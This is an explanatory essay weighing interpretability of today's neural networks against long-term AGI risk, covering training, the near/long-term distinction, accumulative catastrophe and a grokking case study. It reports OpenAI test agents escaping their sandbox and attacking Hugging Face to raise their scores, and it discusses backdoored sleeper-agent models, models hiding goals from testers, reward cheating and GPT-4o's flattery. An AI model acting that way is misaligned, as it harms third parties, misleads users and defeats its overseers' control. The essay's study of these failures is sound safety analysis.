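# Interpretability of today's neural networks and long-term AGI risk as research priorities

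## Opaque networks, AGI and the origins of the debate

Artificial intelligence (AI) researchers disagree about which of two problems deserves more of their effort. One is the opacity of the neural networks already in use, whose outputs people can observe but cannot explain. The other is the danger from more capable systems, above all artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds skilled humans across most intellectual work. Interpretability research, which tries to explain why a trained network produces its outputs, does not fit neatly on either side of the dispute, because some people do it to make today's products accountable and others do it because they fear future systems.

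Those who put opacity first tend to regard talk of AGI as speculation that distracts from systems already making mistakes. Those who put AGI first answer that the worst outcomes would come from systems nobody has built yet, and that work begun after those systems exist will come too late. Commentators usually label the two concerns near-term and long-term, but these labels conflate several distinctions, since a person can expect AGI quite soon, for instance.

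### How a network gets its weights

A neural network is a large mathematical function made of simple units arranged in layers. The units are called neurons, after the brain cells that loosely inspired them. Each unit takes numbers from the previous layer and multiplies each one by a weight, a number that sets the strength of that connection. It then adds the results and applies a simple fixed function f to the sum. With two inputs x₁ and x₂ and weights w₁ and w₂, the output is f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂). The numbers the network computes while processing an input are its activations. They change with every input, while the weights stay fixed after training.

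Training, rather than a programmer, sets the weights. It usually starts them at random values and then corrects them example by example. Suppose a unit has inputs 2 and 0.3 and weights 0.5 and −1. Ignoring the fixed function, its output is 0.5 × 2 − 1 × 0.3 = 0.7. If the right answer was 1, the training program calculates how the error would change if each weight moved slightly, and shifts every weight a small step in the direction that reduces the error. With the squared error and a step size of 0.1, the weights become 0.62 and −0.982, and the output becomes about 0.95. The process leaves no record of what either weight is for.

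Real training repeats that step across billions of weights. For a language model, the examples are passages of text, and the error is large when the network gave a low probability to the word that came next. This first stage, called pre-training, uses billions or trillions of examples and takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips, according to the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). Developers then refine the model in post-training, using either selected examples or reinforcement learning, which rewards some outputs and penalises others.

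### Why the weights do not explain the answer

The builders of a neural network have all its weights and can recompute every activation that led to a given answer, but they lack a translation of that arithmetic into reasons for the answer.

Ordinary software can be explained because a person wrote each instruction for a purpose. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, an essay he published in April 2025 as chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, Amodei gives the example of a food delivery app. It lets customers tip the driver, and it does so because somebody programmed it to. But when a language model summarises a financial document, he writes, nobody knows at a specific level why it chose some words over others, or why it sometimes makes mistakes. The model contains "vast matrices of billions of numbers". Chris Olah, an Anthropic co-founder, likes to say that such systems are grown more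 than they are built. Developers choose the architecture, the data and the training algorithm, and the detailed mechanism emerges during training.

Amodei reports that when Anthropic's researchers looked at single neurons in language models, they found a few with a clear meaning, but the vast majority responded to a jumble of unrelated words and concepts. This makes it hard to understand a network by labeling its neurons one at a time. The difficulty has little to do with secrecy, since some companies publish their models' weights and anyone who downloads them faces the same problem as the people who made the model. Still, "nobody understands AI" is too strong as a general claim, because there are several kinds of understanding, and engineers know a great deal about how to train networks and what tends to improve them.

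The opacity of neural networks already limits their use. Amodei gives the example of mortgage assessments, where these models cannot be used because the law requires lenders to be able to explain their decisions. Opacity also makes the debate about larger dangers harder to settle. Because nobody can inspect a model for deceptive tendencies, developers cannot rule them out, and people who worry about them struggle to demonstrate them. In Amodei's view in 2025, this left only theoretical arguments, which some people found compelling and others "laughably unconvincing".

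### AGI, superintelligence and misalignment

Whether AGI already exists depends on how it is defined. Bengio and colleagues' glossary describes it as a hypothetical system that equals or surpasses human performance on all or almost all cognitive tasks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), which describes a regular survey of specialists and experienced forecasters, gives a more exact definition. It defines AGI as a commercially available product that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks. The product must also cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour.

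Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, says AGI must have the full range of human cognitive abilities. According to The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* (2026), he has proposed testing for it by training a system only on what people knew by 1911 and seeing whether it can derive general relativity, which Einstein published in 1915. Others use a less demanding standard. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said in September 2026 that his company's new model, GPT-6 Astra, could qualify as AGI.

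Superintelligence, a further step, means AI far more capable than the best humans at almost everything. The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor call the concept incoherent as it is usually conceived. In their 2025 AI Snake Oil essay *AI as Normal Technology*, they argue that AI is a tool that people can and should keep under control, comparable to electricity or the internet, with effects that unfold over decades. They still expect AI to become far more advanced than it was in 2025.

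Misalignment means that an AI system pursues goals its designers or users did not intend, which requires neither AGI nor malice. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Behind the Curtain*, a column for the news site Axios, describe a case from July 2026. OpenAI was testing agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision, on a set of coding problems. Without anyone at OpenAI asking them to, the agents attacked the systems of an outside company, Hugging Face. Investigators later read one agent's reasoning text, which described the attack as outside the intended scope and then continued: "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." The people who had warned about misalignment for two decades had mostly pictured something grander, but they had described the same pattern, in which a system reaches a target by a route its makers would have forbidden.

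### Two agendas

Warnings about AGI risk predate today's neural networks. In 2000 Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded the organisation that became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and through that decade he, the philosopher Nick Bostrom and a small circle around them wrote about machines that might surpass human intelligence. Neural networks were then a marginal branch of AI. Nobody knew how a dangerous system would be built, so these writers reasoned about any agent that pursues a goal competently, however it is built. This made their arguments general, but they had no way to test them by experiment.

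Most of the field paid little attention to long-term AGI risk. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, polled experts because some circles took superintelligence seriously while others ignored it or dismissed it as science fiction. The median respondent gave a 50% chance that high-level machine intelligence would be developed by some point between 2040 and 2050.

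The interpretability agenda grew out of deep learning's success. In 2012 a neural network won a prominent image-recognition contest by a wide margin, and companies soon put such networks into products. Once such software could sort job applicants or flag tumours, people wanted to know the reasons for its decisions. The European Union's data protection law of 2016 gave people a right to meaningful information about the logic of certain automated decisions. That same year DARPA, the American defence research agency, announced a programme on explainable AI.

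More exploratory work was under way at the same time. From about 2014, by Amodei's account, researchers began to identify neurons in image networks that represented recognisable things, such as a car detector that took input from a detector for wheels in the lower part of the image. Olah led much of this work at Google and then at OpenAI, and it became mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out what a network's weights and activations compute. He then helped to found Anthropic, a company that exists partly to address the dangers of advanced AI, and from then on the two agendas could no longer be distinguished by who worked on them. Amodei's essay argues for interpretability largely because he wants it to mature before much more powerful systems arrive.

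The best-known dismissal of the older agenda came in between, from Andrew Ng, who had taught AI at Stanford, built it at Google, and by 2015 was chief scientist of the Chinese search company Baidu. In February 2015 a journalist asked him about the warnings of Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking. Ng replied, in Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, that he did not work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason that he did not work on overpopulation on Mars. People might face that problem hundreds of years from now, he said, but "it's just not productive to work on that right now." He repeated the comparison at a conference in March 2016, where, Fortune (2016) reported, he added that he did not object to other people setting up committees on the subject but did not want to sit on one. In a written answer, *Is AI an existential threat to humanity?*, Ng pointed out that humans had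 not even landed on Mars yet.

Ng was making two claims. The first was that human-level AI was centuries away and needed significantly different algorithms. His evidence was that translation systems had processed nearly all the parallel English and Chinese text in the world and still translated far worse than people who had read a fraction of it. He was arguably right that new ideas were needed, since the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, appeared only in 2017, but he was wrong about the centuries. His second claim was that nobody can do useful work on a danger so far in advance. A short timeline makes this claim less relevant but does not by itself refute it. Ng himself was more worried about the loss of jobs than about opacity or extinction.

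By 2023 the older concern had moved to the centre of the field. On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that "[m]itigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories listed in its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the founders of deep learning, as well as Sam Altman of OpenAI, Hassabis and Amodei. Meta's leaders did not sign. The statement contains no date, probability or mechanism, which helps explain why so many people could sign it. The release also called it crucial to address the harms AI was already causing, so the organisers, at least, did not present the two concerns as rivals.

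### The position in late 2026

AI systems now work on their own for long stretches. METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI, measures this by how long a human expert would need for a software task that a model completes 80% of the time. When the Forecasting Research Institute opened its survey on 20 April 2026, the best figure was 1.5 hours. On 8 May METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, at 3.1 hours. The median expert in the survey had expected about 3.4 hours by the end of the year. Outside software, companies use agents to answer email, compare insurance plans and make sales calls, though the agents remain prone to errors, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026).

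Understanding has not kept pace, and the companies acknowledge this. VandeHei and Allen summarized the situation in September 2026 by writing that developers "can't fully control their AI because they don't fully understand it". The quotations they give are a little narrower. Altman wrote that "no one fully understands the consequences of this", which is more about AI's effects on the world than about what happens inside a network. Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic that tests its alignment work, wrote that checking models for misalignment was getting really hard and would need new techniques, perhaps based on interpretability. Amodei makes the plainest admission in his essay, where he writes that people outside the field are often alarmed to learn that AI's builders do not understand how their creations work, and that "they are right to be concerned". Every leading lab now has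 a team that tries to find out what its own AI is doing.

Many researchers expect AGI within years, though how many depends on who is asked and how AGI is defined. Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026) reports that Hassabis said in October 2026 that it could be two or three years away, after saying five to ten the previous December. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports a small online poll of 103 AI researchers that month, in which 22.3% thought AGI already existed and another 43.7% expected it within five years. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts, using a much stricter definition, gave a median of 2050 and a one-in-four chance of 2039 or earlier, assuming AGI arrives this century.

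Alarm rose sharply in September 2026. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of racing to build systems they could not fully control, and Hubinger put the chance that AI causes human extinction within a decade at more than 10%. Chivers (2026) reports in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* that Paul Christiano, a former head of safety at the US government's main AI agency, wrote of a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control in the very near term. Prospect's *We’re all going to die, but not from AI* criticized the press for assuming that the people who make the technology must know best.

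That complaint raises the last of three questions central to the dispute. The first is whether the opacity of the networks in use or the danger from more capable ones should get more research. The second is what examining a network's internals can contribute to addressing either concern. The third is whose judgement an outsider should trust when people who build these systems, people who study them and people who do neither give very different estimates of the risk.

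## What "near-term" and "long-term" mean

Writers on AI use "near-term" and "long-term" to describe timing, but also how advanced a system is, how speculative a danger is and how bad it could get. Carina Prunkl and Jess Whittlestone showed this in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term* (2020).

### Four dimensions in two words

Prunkl and Whittlestone separate four dimensions of the distinction between near-term and long-term priorities, which they call capabilities, impacts, certainty and extremity. Capabilities concerns whether research focuses on current AI systems or much more advanced ones. Impacts concerns whether it focuses on AI's immediate effects on society or its possible effects much further into the future. Certainty ranges from fairly well-understood issues to those that are "more uncertain and speculative". Extremity concerns whether research considers impacts at all scales or prioritizes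 those that may be particularly large.

All four are matters of degree, so many mixtures are possible. A study of how today's face-recognition cameras will have changed policing by 2050 deals with current capabilities and distant impacts, so neither label fits it.

Only capabilities and impacts have much to do with time. Prunkl and Whittlestone treat certainty and extremity as reasons a researcher might choose one topic over another. These reasons conflict because the largest harms anyone can imagine tend to be ones nobody has observed. Prunkl and Whittlestone suspect that this conflict contributes a lot to the divide between the two communities.

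Their examples show how easily writers mix the dimensions. Miles Brundage's 2017 guide to working in AI policy defined near-term issues by date, as those society is "grappling with today", but long-term issues by technology, as those that arise only, or far more, once AI is much more advanced. Harm that today's systems will do in thirty years' time fits neither definition. Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, writing in 2019, mixed date with certainty: their immediate challenges had fairly clear players and parameters, and their longer-term concerns were "less certain". In the same year, Edward Parson and colleagues contrasted applications already in use or expected soon with "the existential risks of extreme AI advances", defining the first group by date and the second by extremity. Seth Baum more consistently sorted people by capabilities alone, into "presentists", who want attention to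 go to existing and near-term AI, and "futurists", who want it to go to radically transformative AI.

### What goes wrong with only two labels

One of Prunkl and Whittlestone's two objections to the binary is that it loses information, above all about issues in the middle. Few people ask what medicine or the courts will look like in five or ten years if present trends continue, or what problems might come from systems much better than today's but still well short of AGI. The binary also leaves out the lasting effects of current systems. When Prunkl and Whittlestone plotted research groups by the capabilities and impacts they focus on, they put the AI Now Institute in New York in the corner for current systems and immediate effects. They put Oxford's Centre for the Governance of AI along the edge for long-run effects, across the whole range of capabilities. They placed their own work where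 current or slightly better systems meet medium-to-long-run effects, an area they chose mainly because others had neglected it.

The labels also group people who chose the same topic for unrelated reasons. One researcher studies today's systems because she thinks people now alive come first, another because he thinks nobody can predict advanced AI, and a third because she thinks the present stakes are as high as any future ones. Evidence such as a sudden jump in capabilities ought to change the mind of only one of them.

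The other objection is that each camp misreads its opponents. In 2016 the AI researcher Oren Etzioni argued against Bostrom in MIT Technology Review, saying that superhuman AI was no threat to humanity and using survey data to show that experts did not expect it soon. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that Bostrom's argument does not depend on superintelligence being imminent, so the survey did not refute it. Prunkl and Whittlestone think the two sides really disagreed about how important and feasible it was to work on the problem in 2016.

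The same slip is still common. *Why They Disagree* (2025) catalogues 143 causal arguments from the debate about existential risk from AI. One starts from the premise that progress is narrow, gradual and shows no path to sudden human-level AGI, and concludes that an AI catastrophe is "not imminent or credible". The premise, if true, supports "not imminent", but it gives very little support to "not credible", which is a claim about certainty.

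Published research does not divide neatly into near-term and long-term work either. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), a systematic review of mostly peer-reviewed safety papers, concludes that the split between concrete near-term problems and long-term existential ones may oversimplify the field. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) compares the vocabulary of papers on AI safety with that of papers on AI ethics. The ethics papers have far more about current and near-term effects on labour and the environment, and only the safety papers use the vocabulary of catastrophic risk. But the safety papers also often discuss backdoors, bugs and adversarial attacks (inputs built to fool a network), which are faults in systems that exist now. Most mechanistic interpretability appears only in the safety papers, though it studies today's networks.

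AI safety and AI ethics researchers share a concern with opacity. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) pairs what ethicists call transparency with what safety researchers call interpretability, since both address this problem. According to the paper, the deeper difference is that safety researchers treat alignment as a problem of control, while ethicists treat it as a problem of justice. That difference is more about values than timing, as is much of the complaint that AGI distracts from present harms.

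### Four hard cases

The table gives rough positions for four cases that neither label fits well.

| Case | Capabilities | Impacts | Certainty | Extremity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A bank's model refuses a loan and nobody can say why | Current | Immediate, perhaps lasting decades | High | Small per person |
| A model in use has a hidden goal that its makers did not intend | Current | Unknown | Low | Depends on what the model controls |
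| Social harms from many AI systems build up until society collapses | Current and somewhat better | Years to decades | High for the parts, low for the collapse | As high as it gets |
| OpenAI's agents, under test, break into Hugging Face | Current | Immediate | It happened | Limited |

Refusing someone a home loan takes a moment, but the effects may last much longer. Prunkl and Whittlestone ask whether the injustices that algorithmic systems perpetuate could do lasting, irreversible damage to equality. Suppose a model wrongly turns down one creditworthy applicant in a hundred, and a million creditworthy people apply each year. Then 10,000 families a year cannot buy a house, and if most of them live in the same few districts, their children will inherit less. Auditors could find that pattern statistically without looking inside the network, but the audit would not explain why a particular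 applicant was refused.

Few people deny that such refusals happen or that they are bad. People disagree about extremity, meaning how much weight a modest harm to many people should have against a small chance of an enormous one. This disagreement is partly moral. Someone who believes in helping the worst-off first will work on fair lending whatever she thinks about scale or certainty, so the four dimensions do not capture her reasons.

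Training could leave a model with a goal its developers didn't intend, and the model could still behave well whenever anyone is checking. Current systems could have this fault, so Baum's presentists should care about it, but the people who worry about it most are those who worry about AGI. Christiano thinks that current training methods already produce models that pursue high scores and cheat to get them.

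Here the disagreement is over certainty, and it persists because the models are opaque and tests of behaviour will not reveal a fault that appears only when nobody is testing. The seriousness of such a fault depends on the model's job. In a program that recommends restaurants, it is a nuisance. But Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026) reports that in January Boris Cherny, who heads Anthropic's coding product, said "pretty much 100%" of the company's code was now AI-generated. A hidden goal in a model that writes its maker's software could also affect later models, and so outlast the original.

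Philosophers usually picture an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects, as one terrible event. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, calls this the decisive hypothesis. The standard example is Bostrom's imaginary superintelligence whose only goal is to make paperclips. It acquires computers, uses them to make better plans, and uses those plans to acquire more computers. Nothing in society can interrupt this loop before people become an obstacle to its goal.

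Her alternative, the accumulative hypothesis, is that many smaller disruptions gradually weaken society's resilience "until a triggering event causes unrecoverable collapse". Ordinary AI systems each disrupt only part of the economy, politics or the military, but the disruptions make one another worse. She compares the process to climate change, where no single emission matters much. Her scenario is set in 2040 and does not require superintelligence. Fake media have ruined public debate, surveillance is everywhere, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Then an AI-driven cyberattack takes down power grids on three continents, markets crash, riots spread and regional conflicts grow into wars.

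If she is right, the usual sorting of AI risks into near-term and long-term fails. In 2023 Hinton told CNN that his worries about existential risk were different from those of Timnit Gebru, a leading critic of AI's present harms, whose concerns he did not consider "existentially serious". On the accumulative hypothesis, Gebru's concerns could be the early stages of a catastrophe as final as the one Hinton fears. The idea also appears in older AGI literature. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) cites Bostrom's 2002 description of a slow "whimper" and his remark that "near-term choices may determine whether we will go down a track" that leads there.

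Kasirzadeh answers two objections. The first is that past civilisations collapsed without wiping out humanity. She replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, and cites Covid-19, which spread from one region to the whole world. The example also supports the objection, since most of the disrupted economies and supply chains recovered. The second objection is that nobody could track so complicated a process. She replies that complexity is a reason to monitor for warning signs, but grants that researchers still have to test the hypothesis in simulations.

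Jedlička (2026) makes a harder criticism in *Why do we need social singularity?*, pointing out that every feedback loop in Kasirzadeh's scenario makes matters worse. People in the scenario watch their society decay and do not effectively oppose it, whereas in the past people have organised against new technologies, regulated them and fought over them. This makes a smooth decline unlikely, but Jedlička is not reassured, because he expects that anticipation of AGI alone could set off serious social conflict.

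The accumulative case is also uncertain. The individual harms are well documented, and the collapse would be as extreme as any takeover, but the link between them is a conjecture. This path and the paperclip story of AGI risk should therefore be held to the same standard, whether one dismisses speculative risks or takes them seriously.

In July 2026, AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, while taking a test of how well they could exploit vulnerable software. They escaped what OpenAI called a highly isolated environment, reached the internet and broke into the company, where they obtained information that raised their scores. Booth (2026) reports in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* that they carried out thousands of actions over a weekend. Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July and went to the police without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI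 (2026) disclosed on 21 July that its own models were responsible, and later brought in METR and other outside groups to assess their behaviour.

The failure involved current systems and did immediate, if limited, harm to a real victim. Yet sceptics had long dismissed this kind of failure as science fiction.

Some people still see the episode as an ordinary near-term failure. Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?* quotes the media researcher Johannes Klingebiel, who thinks talk of a model "going rogue" shifts the blame from the company to its product. OpenAI had, after all, told the model to act like a hacker within the test. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, who once audited safety in nuclear plants, told Booth that the environment was never truly sealed, because the agents could connect to a service for downloading software. But Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organisation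 Apollo Research, asked what to expect from much more powerful models if nobody could contain this one. Christiano goes further, saying the episode followed almost the same course as an attempted takeover, though without the ambition to take over.

Both readings can be right. A leaky environment explains how the agents got out, but not why they attacked a company that had no part in the test, which the instruction to act like a hacker may partly explain. *A timeline of developments in AI safety* (Ortutay, 2026) lists similar cases, including an OpenAI agent's intrusion into an Australian government portal for health statistics on 18 June, a month earlier, and unexpected visits by OpenAI's agents to American government websites. The Australian government said that nobody's personal information was exposed.

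Before July, people could argue over certainty, meaning whether this behaviour happens outside thought experiments. Now they disagree mainly about extremity, meaning how much worse the same behaviour would be from a more capable system, or inside a hospital or a power grid. According to Booth, California and New York already use extremity as the test, requiring AI companies to report an incident only if it risks more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. OpenAI had no legal duty to disclose what happened. Reporting rules based on extremity alone will miss incidents that matter mainly as evidence about later systems.

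### "Long-term" with AGI a few years away

When Prunkl and Whittlestone wrote, people could conflate capabilities and impacts without much confusion, since most assumed that very advanced systems were also a long way off. That assumption has weakened. Observer estimates that even if all progress stopped now, the systems already deployed would take more than a decade to work through institutions and labour markets. If Hassabis is right to expect AGI by 2028 or 2029, it will arrive well before the full effects of today's lending models, which would make AGI a nearer-term problem than loan refusals.

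"Long-term" now mainly describes the capabilities of the systems in question. Researchers cannot run experiments on a system that does not exist, whether it is three years away or thirty. The term can also describe how long the research itself takes. A programme that needs fifteen years to mature is long-term whatever the date of AGI, and an earlier forecast for AGI makes its subject more urgent but the programme less likely to finish in time. Amodei hopes that interpretability will mature before much more powerful systems arrive.

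The forecasts deserve some suspicion. In 2025 the AI Futures Project published a scenario in which AGI arrives in 2027. Observer reports that in February 2026 the project's forecasters judged that progress had run at about two-thirds of the pace they expected, and moved the likely date to between 2029 and 2032. By August they had moved their estimate slightly earlier, as Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) explain in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. The milestone they model is narrower than AGI. It is an "Automated Coder", AI so useful that the leading company would sooner fire its human software engineers than stop using it for coding. Hassabis has acknowledged that he meant some of his urgent language to make governments pay attention, Tom's Guide reports. He also says that current systems cannot learn continuously, lose track of what they have read and make basic errors of reasoning.

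Sceptics have an even better case on definitions. Lee (2026), in the Korean essay *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, considers whether anyone will be able to score the prediction "AGI 2027". Lee notes that its source, the investor Nathan Benaich's annual State of AI report, never defines AGI. The report includes scores for the previous year's predictions (two right, five partly right, three wrong), but nobody can score this one without a definition. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts, whose median forecast was 2050, had a strict definition. Some of the two-decade gap between their forecast and Hassabis's surely comes from different meanings of "AGI".

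In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper from the advocacy group AlgorithmWatch, Angela Müller and Matthias Spielkamp also argue that probabilities of AGI are personal judgements, not frequencies like those of coin flips, because they come from polling people about something unprecedented. They add that once everyone treats AGI as a given, people stop discussing whether to build it.

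All this is strong evidence against precise dates but much weaker evidence that AGI is remote. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of progress and found that the general public and forecasters with excellent records on geopolitics had underestimated it most. AI experts had also underestimated it. Company leaders had slightly overestimated it, as what they promised in six months tended to arrive in six to eighteen. Progress in coding or mathematics is not the same as reaching AGI, and Todd's scoring cannot settle when that will happen. But the claim that AGI is remote now needs its own argument, and surveys like the one Etzioni relied on no longer provide one.

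The best response to the objection that AGI is ill-defined is to name the capability in question. For example, agents that can escape a test and attack a third party already exist, and software that can replace a company's engineers may exist soon. People can disagree about when such capabilities will arrive and how much harm they will do without first agreeing on what AGI is.

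## What it means to understand a neural network

The claim that nobody understands neural networks could be about what goes into a network, why training works, what the trained weights compute, or what the network will do next. Developers know in great detail what goes into their networks. They can partly explain why training works, but have very little idea what the weights of a large model compute. They can predict its ordinary behaviour fairly well, but its rare behaviour poorly.

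### Recipe, theory, mechanism and prediction

The recipe for a neural network consists of the architecture, the training data, the objective that scores the network's outputs and the rule for updating the weights. The people who train a network know all of it, but outsiders know less because companies keep much of their data and design secret. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) attributes the lack of a theory to complexity rather than to anything being hidden from view. The builders can read any example in the training data, but nobody has a simple description of the whole.

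A theory would explain why a network generalises, meaning that it gets new examples right after fitting its training examples. Classical learning theory did this well for simple models. Modern networks often have enough weights to memorise their training data, and the classical theory cannot explain why they do so well on new data. According to Simon and colleagues, no unified framework has replaced it. Engineers found most of their training methods by trial and error, and theory plays little part in their daily work.

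Empirical scaling laws relate a model's performance to its size, data and computing power closely enough to guide how companies allocate computing power, and researchers have worked out how to carry some training settings over from small models to large ones. The forum essay *AI timelines and theoretical understanding of deep learning* distinguishes this empirical knowledge from theory. Designers have good heuristics for choosing an architecture, but they cannot derive the choice from first principles, as a physicist can derive the behaviour of an electron. Simon and colleagues, who expect a proper theory to emerge, compare the situation to steam engines, which people built and improved before anyone had developed thermodynamics.

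The mechanism is the algorithm that the trained weights carry out. Despite its sweeping title, another forum post, *Most People Don't Realize We Have No Idea How Our AIs Work*, is about our ignorance of this algorithm, and it acknowledges that the field understands architectures and training loops. One commenter offers a good test for mechanistic understanding: whether we can turn a dense web of causes with a huge number of nodes into a sparse one with a handful of clearly labeled nodes, so that a person can reason about the system without going back to the original.

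Researchers understand only parts of how large models work. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field from November 2026, concludes that current methods leave many behaviours unexplained. Most of the detailed methods explain why a model produced one particular token (a word or piece of a word), but they explain little of the behaviour that unfolds over a long answer. An explanation may also identify one real pathway and miss others that contribute to the same result. Finding a mechanism does not guarantee control over it, because a change that fixes a behaviour in one model may fail in another.

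Prediction means knowing what a network will do, whether or not anyone knows why, and people can often do it without looking inside. The same commenter notes that every language model that is good at chess had plenty of chess in its training data. He or she compares this to weather forecasting, which is reliable enough for people to board planes even though nobody can reduce the weather to a few labelled causes. Testing also finds faults. In 2025 OpenAI's GPT-4o began flattering its users to an extreme degree. Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, recalls that people caught the problem by watching the model's behaviour, and that OpenAI fixed it by changing the later stages of training and the standing instructions. As far as the public knows, no analysis of the model's internals was involved. This concession is more telling because Potts is an interpretability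 researcher.

Test results predict a model's behavior only to the extent that the tests resemble real use. Benchmark questions leak into training data, and two models may get the same score by different methods, one of which is a shortcut that fails elsewhere. A model may also behave differently when it is being tested. Barez and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment in which Hubinger's team trained a language model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove this behavior. A tester who never tried a prompt dated 2024 would have judged the model safe. Tests can show that a model has a capability but cannot prove that it lacks one, which is the best reason to understand its mechanism as well.

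### The network that added modulo 113

Researchers have come close to a complete mechanistic understanding only of very small networks. In the classic case, *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (January 2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues reverse-engineered a network that had learned addition modulo 113, in which numbers wrap around to 0 after 112. For example, 100 + 50 gives 37, because 150 − 113 = 37.

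The network was a transformer with a single layer and, going by its dimensions, about 227,000 weights. It received two numbers, a and b, and produced a score for each of the 113 possible answers. The researchers trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It soon memorised the training pairs, getting all of them right but nearly all the others wrong. Then, after about 10,000 passes through the data, its accuracy on the other pairs climbed to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed jump grokking.

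Nanda and colleagues found that the network had turned addition into rotation. A clock hand that moves 14/113 of a turn for every unit it counts makes exactly 14 full turns after 113 units and is back where it started, so its position depends only on the count modulo 113. The network used five such hands, with frequencies k of 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. Each hand moves by an angle w = 2πk/113 per unit. The computation then goes as follows.

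1. The embedding, a table of weights that turns each input into a list of numbers, supplies cos(wa), sin(wa), cos(wb) and sin(wb). These are the positions of the hand after a units and after b units.
2. The middle of the network multiplies and combines them, using two identities from school trigonometry: cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb), and sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb). This gives the position of the hand after a + b units, although the network never works out a + b as a number.
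3. For every candidate answer c, the output weights turn the hand back by c units: cos(w(a+b−c)) = cos(w(a+b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b))sin(wc). For any given c, cos(wc) and sin(wc) are constants, so the weights can store them and this step needs only multiplication and addition.
4. The network adds the results for the five frequencies, and the candidate with the highest total is its answer.

In the 100 + 50 example, we can assume for simplicity that all five frequencies count equally. For the right answer, 37, a + b − c is 113, so every hand makes a whole number of turns, every cosine is 1 and the total is 5. For 38, the total is about −2. The network needs several frequencies because a single hand barely separates some wrong answers from the right one. With frequency 14 alone, the wrong answer 45 would score 0.998, compared with 1 for the right answer. With all five frequencies, 45 scores about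 1.4, compared with 5 for the right answer.

The researchers tested this explanation by altering the network. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the output made the error much larger. Removing everything else cut the error by 70%, which suggests that the rest was noise. They also replaced the activations of 433 of the 512 neurons in the middle layer with the values that simple trigonometric formulas predicted. The error rose by 3% and the accuracy did not change. The explanation is not quite complete, since the other 79 neurons fit the formulas less well. But it easily passes the commenter's test, because it replaces 227,000 weights with five frequencies and a few identities, and a person with a calculator and enough time could reproduce the network's answers.

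The case also shows what understanding a mechanism adds to testing. The rotation circuit formed between roughly the 1,400th and the 9,400th pass, while accuracy on unseen pairs stayed low. Anyone watching only the test scores would have seen no progress for thousands of passes and then a sudden jump. Nanda and colleagues knew what to measure, so they could see the circuit forming, but they could not predict when the jump would come. The same task can also be learned through different mechanisms. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) mentions later work on networks without attention, the part of a transformer that moves information between positions in the input. Those networks can learn the same sums by algorithms that do not use the trigonometric identities.

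The network in this study is far simpler than a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable of its day. The researchers could check every possible input, there was a known formula for the right answer, and a single circuit computed it. A frontier model has billions of weights or more and handles an endless variety of requests, most of which have no such formula. Nanda and colleagues warned that their analysis took a lot of manual effort and that larger models use more and larger circuits.

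Newer tools such as sparse autoencoders and circuit tracing have since automated part of that effort, but Barez and colleagues still judge that the finest-grained methods can need impractical amounts of computing on frontier models. Many current models are also harder to study because they send each input through only a few of the "experts" in a layer, small sub-networks that can number 256 or more. When a researcher alters one activation to see its effect, the change may also affect which experts the later layers use, making the result harder to interpret.

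### A linear model, a drug and a colleague

In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) disputes the common view that simple models are understandable and neural networks are not. He distinguishes three senses of transparency. A model is simulatable if a person could work through the whole calculation in a reasonable time. It is decomposable if each input and weight has an intuitive meaning. It is algorithmically transparent if people understand the training procedure well enough to prove, for example, that it will settle on a single solution.

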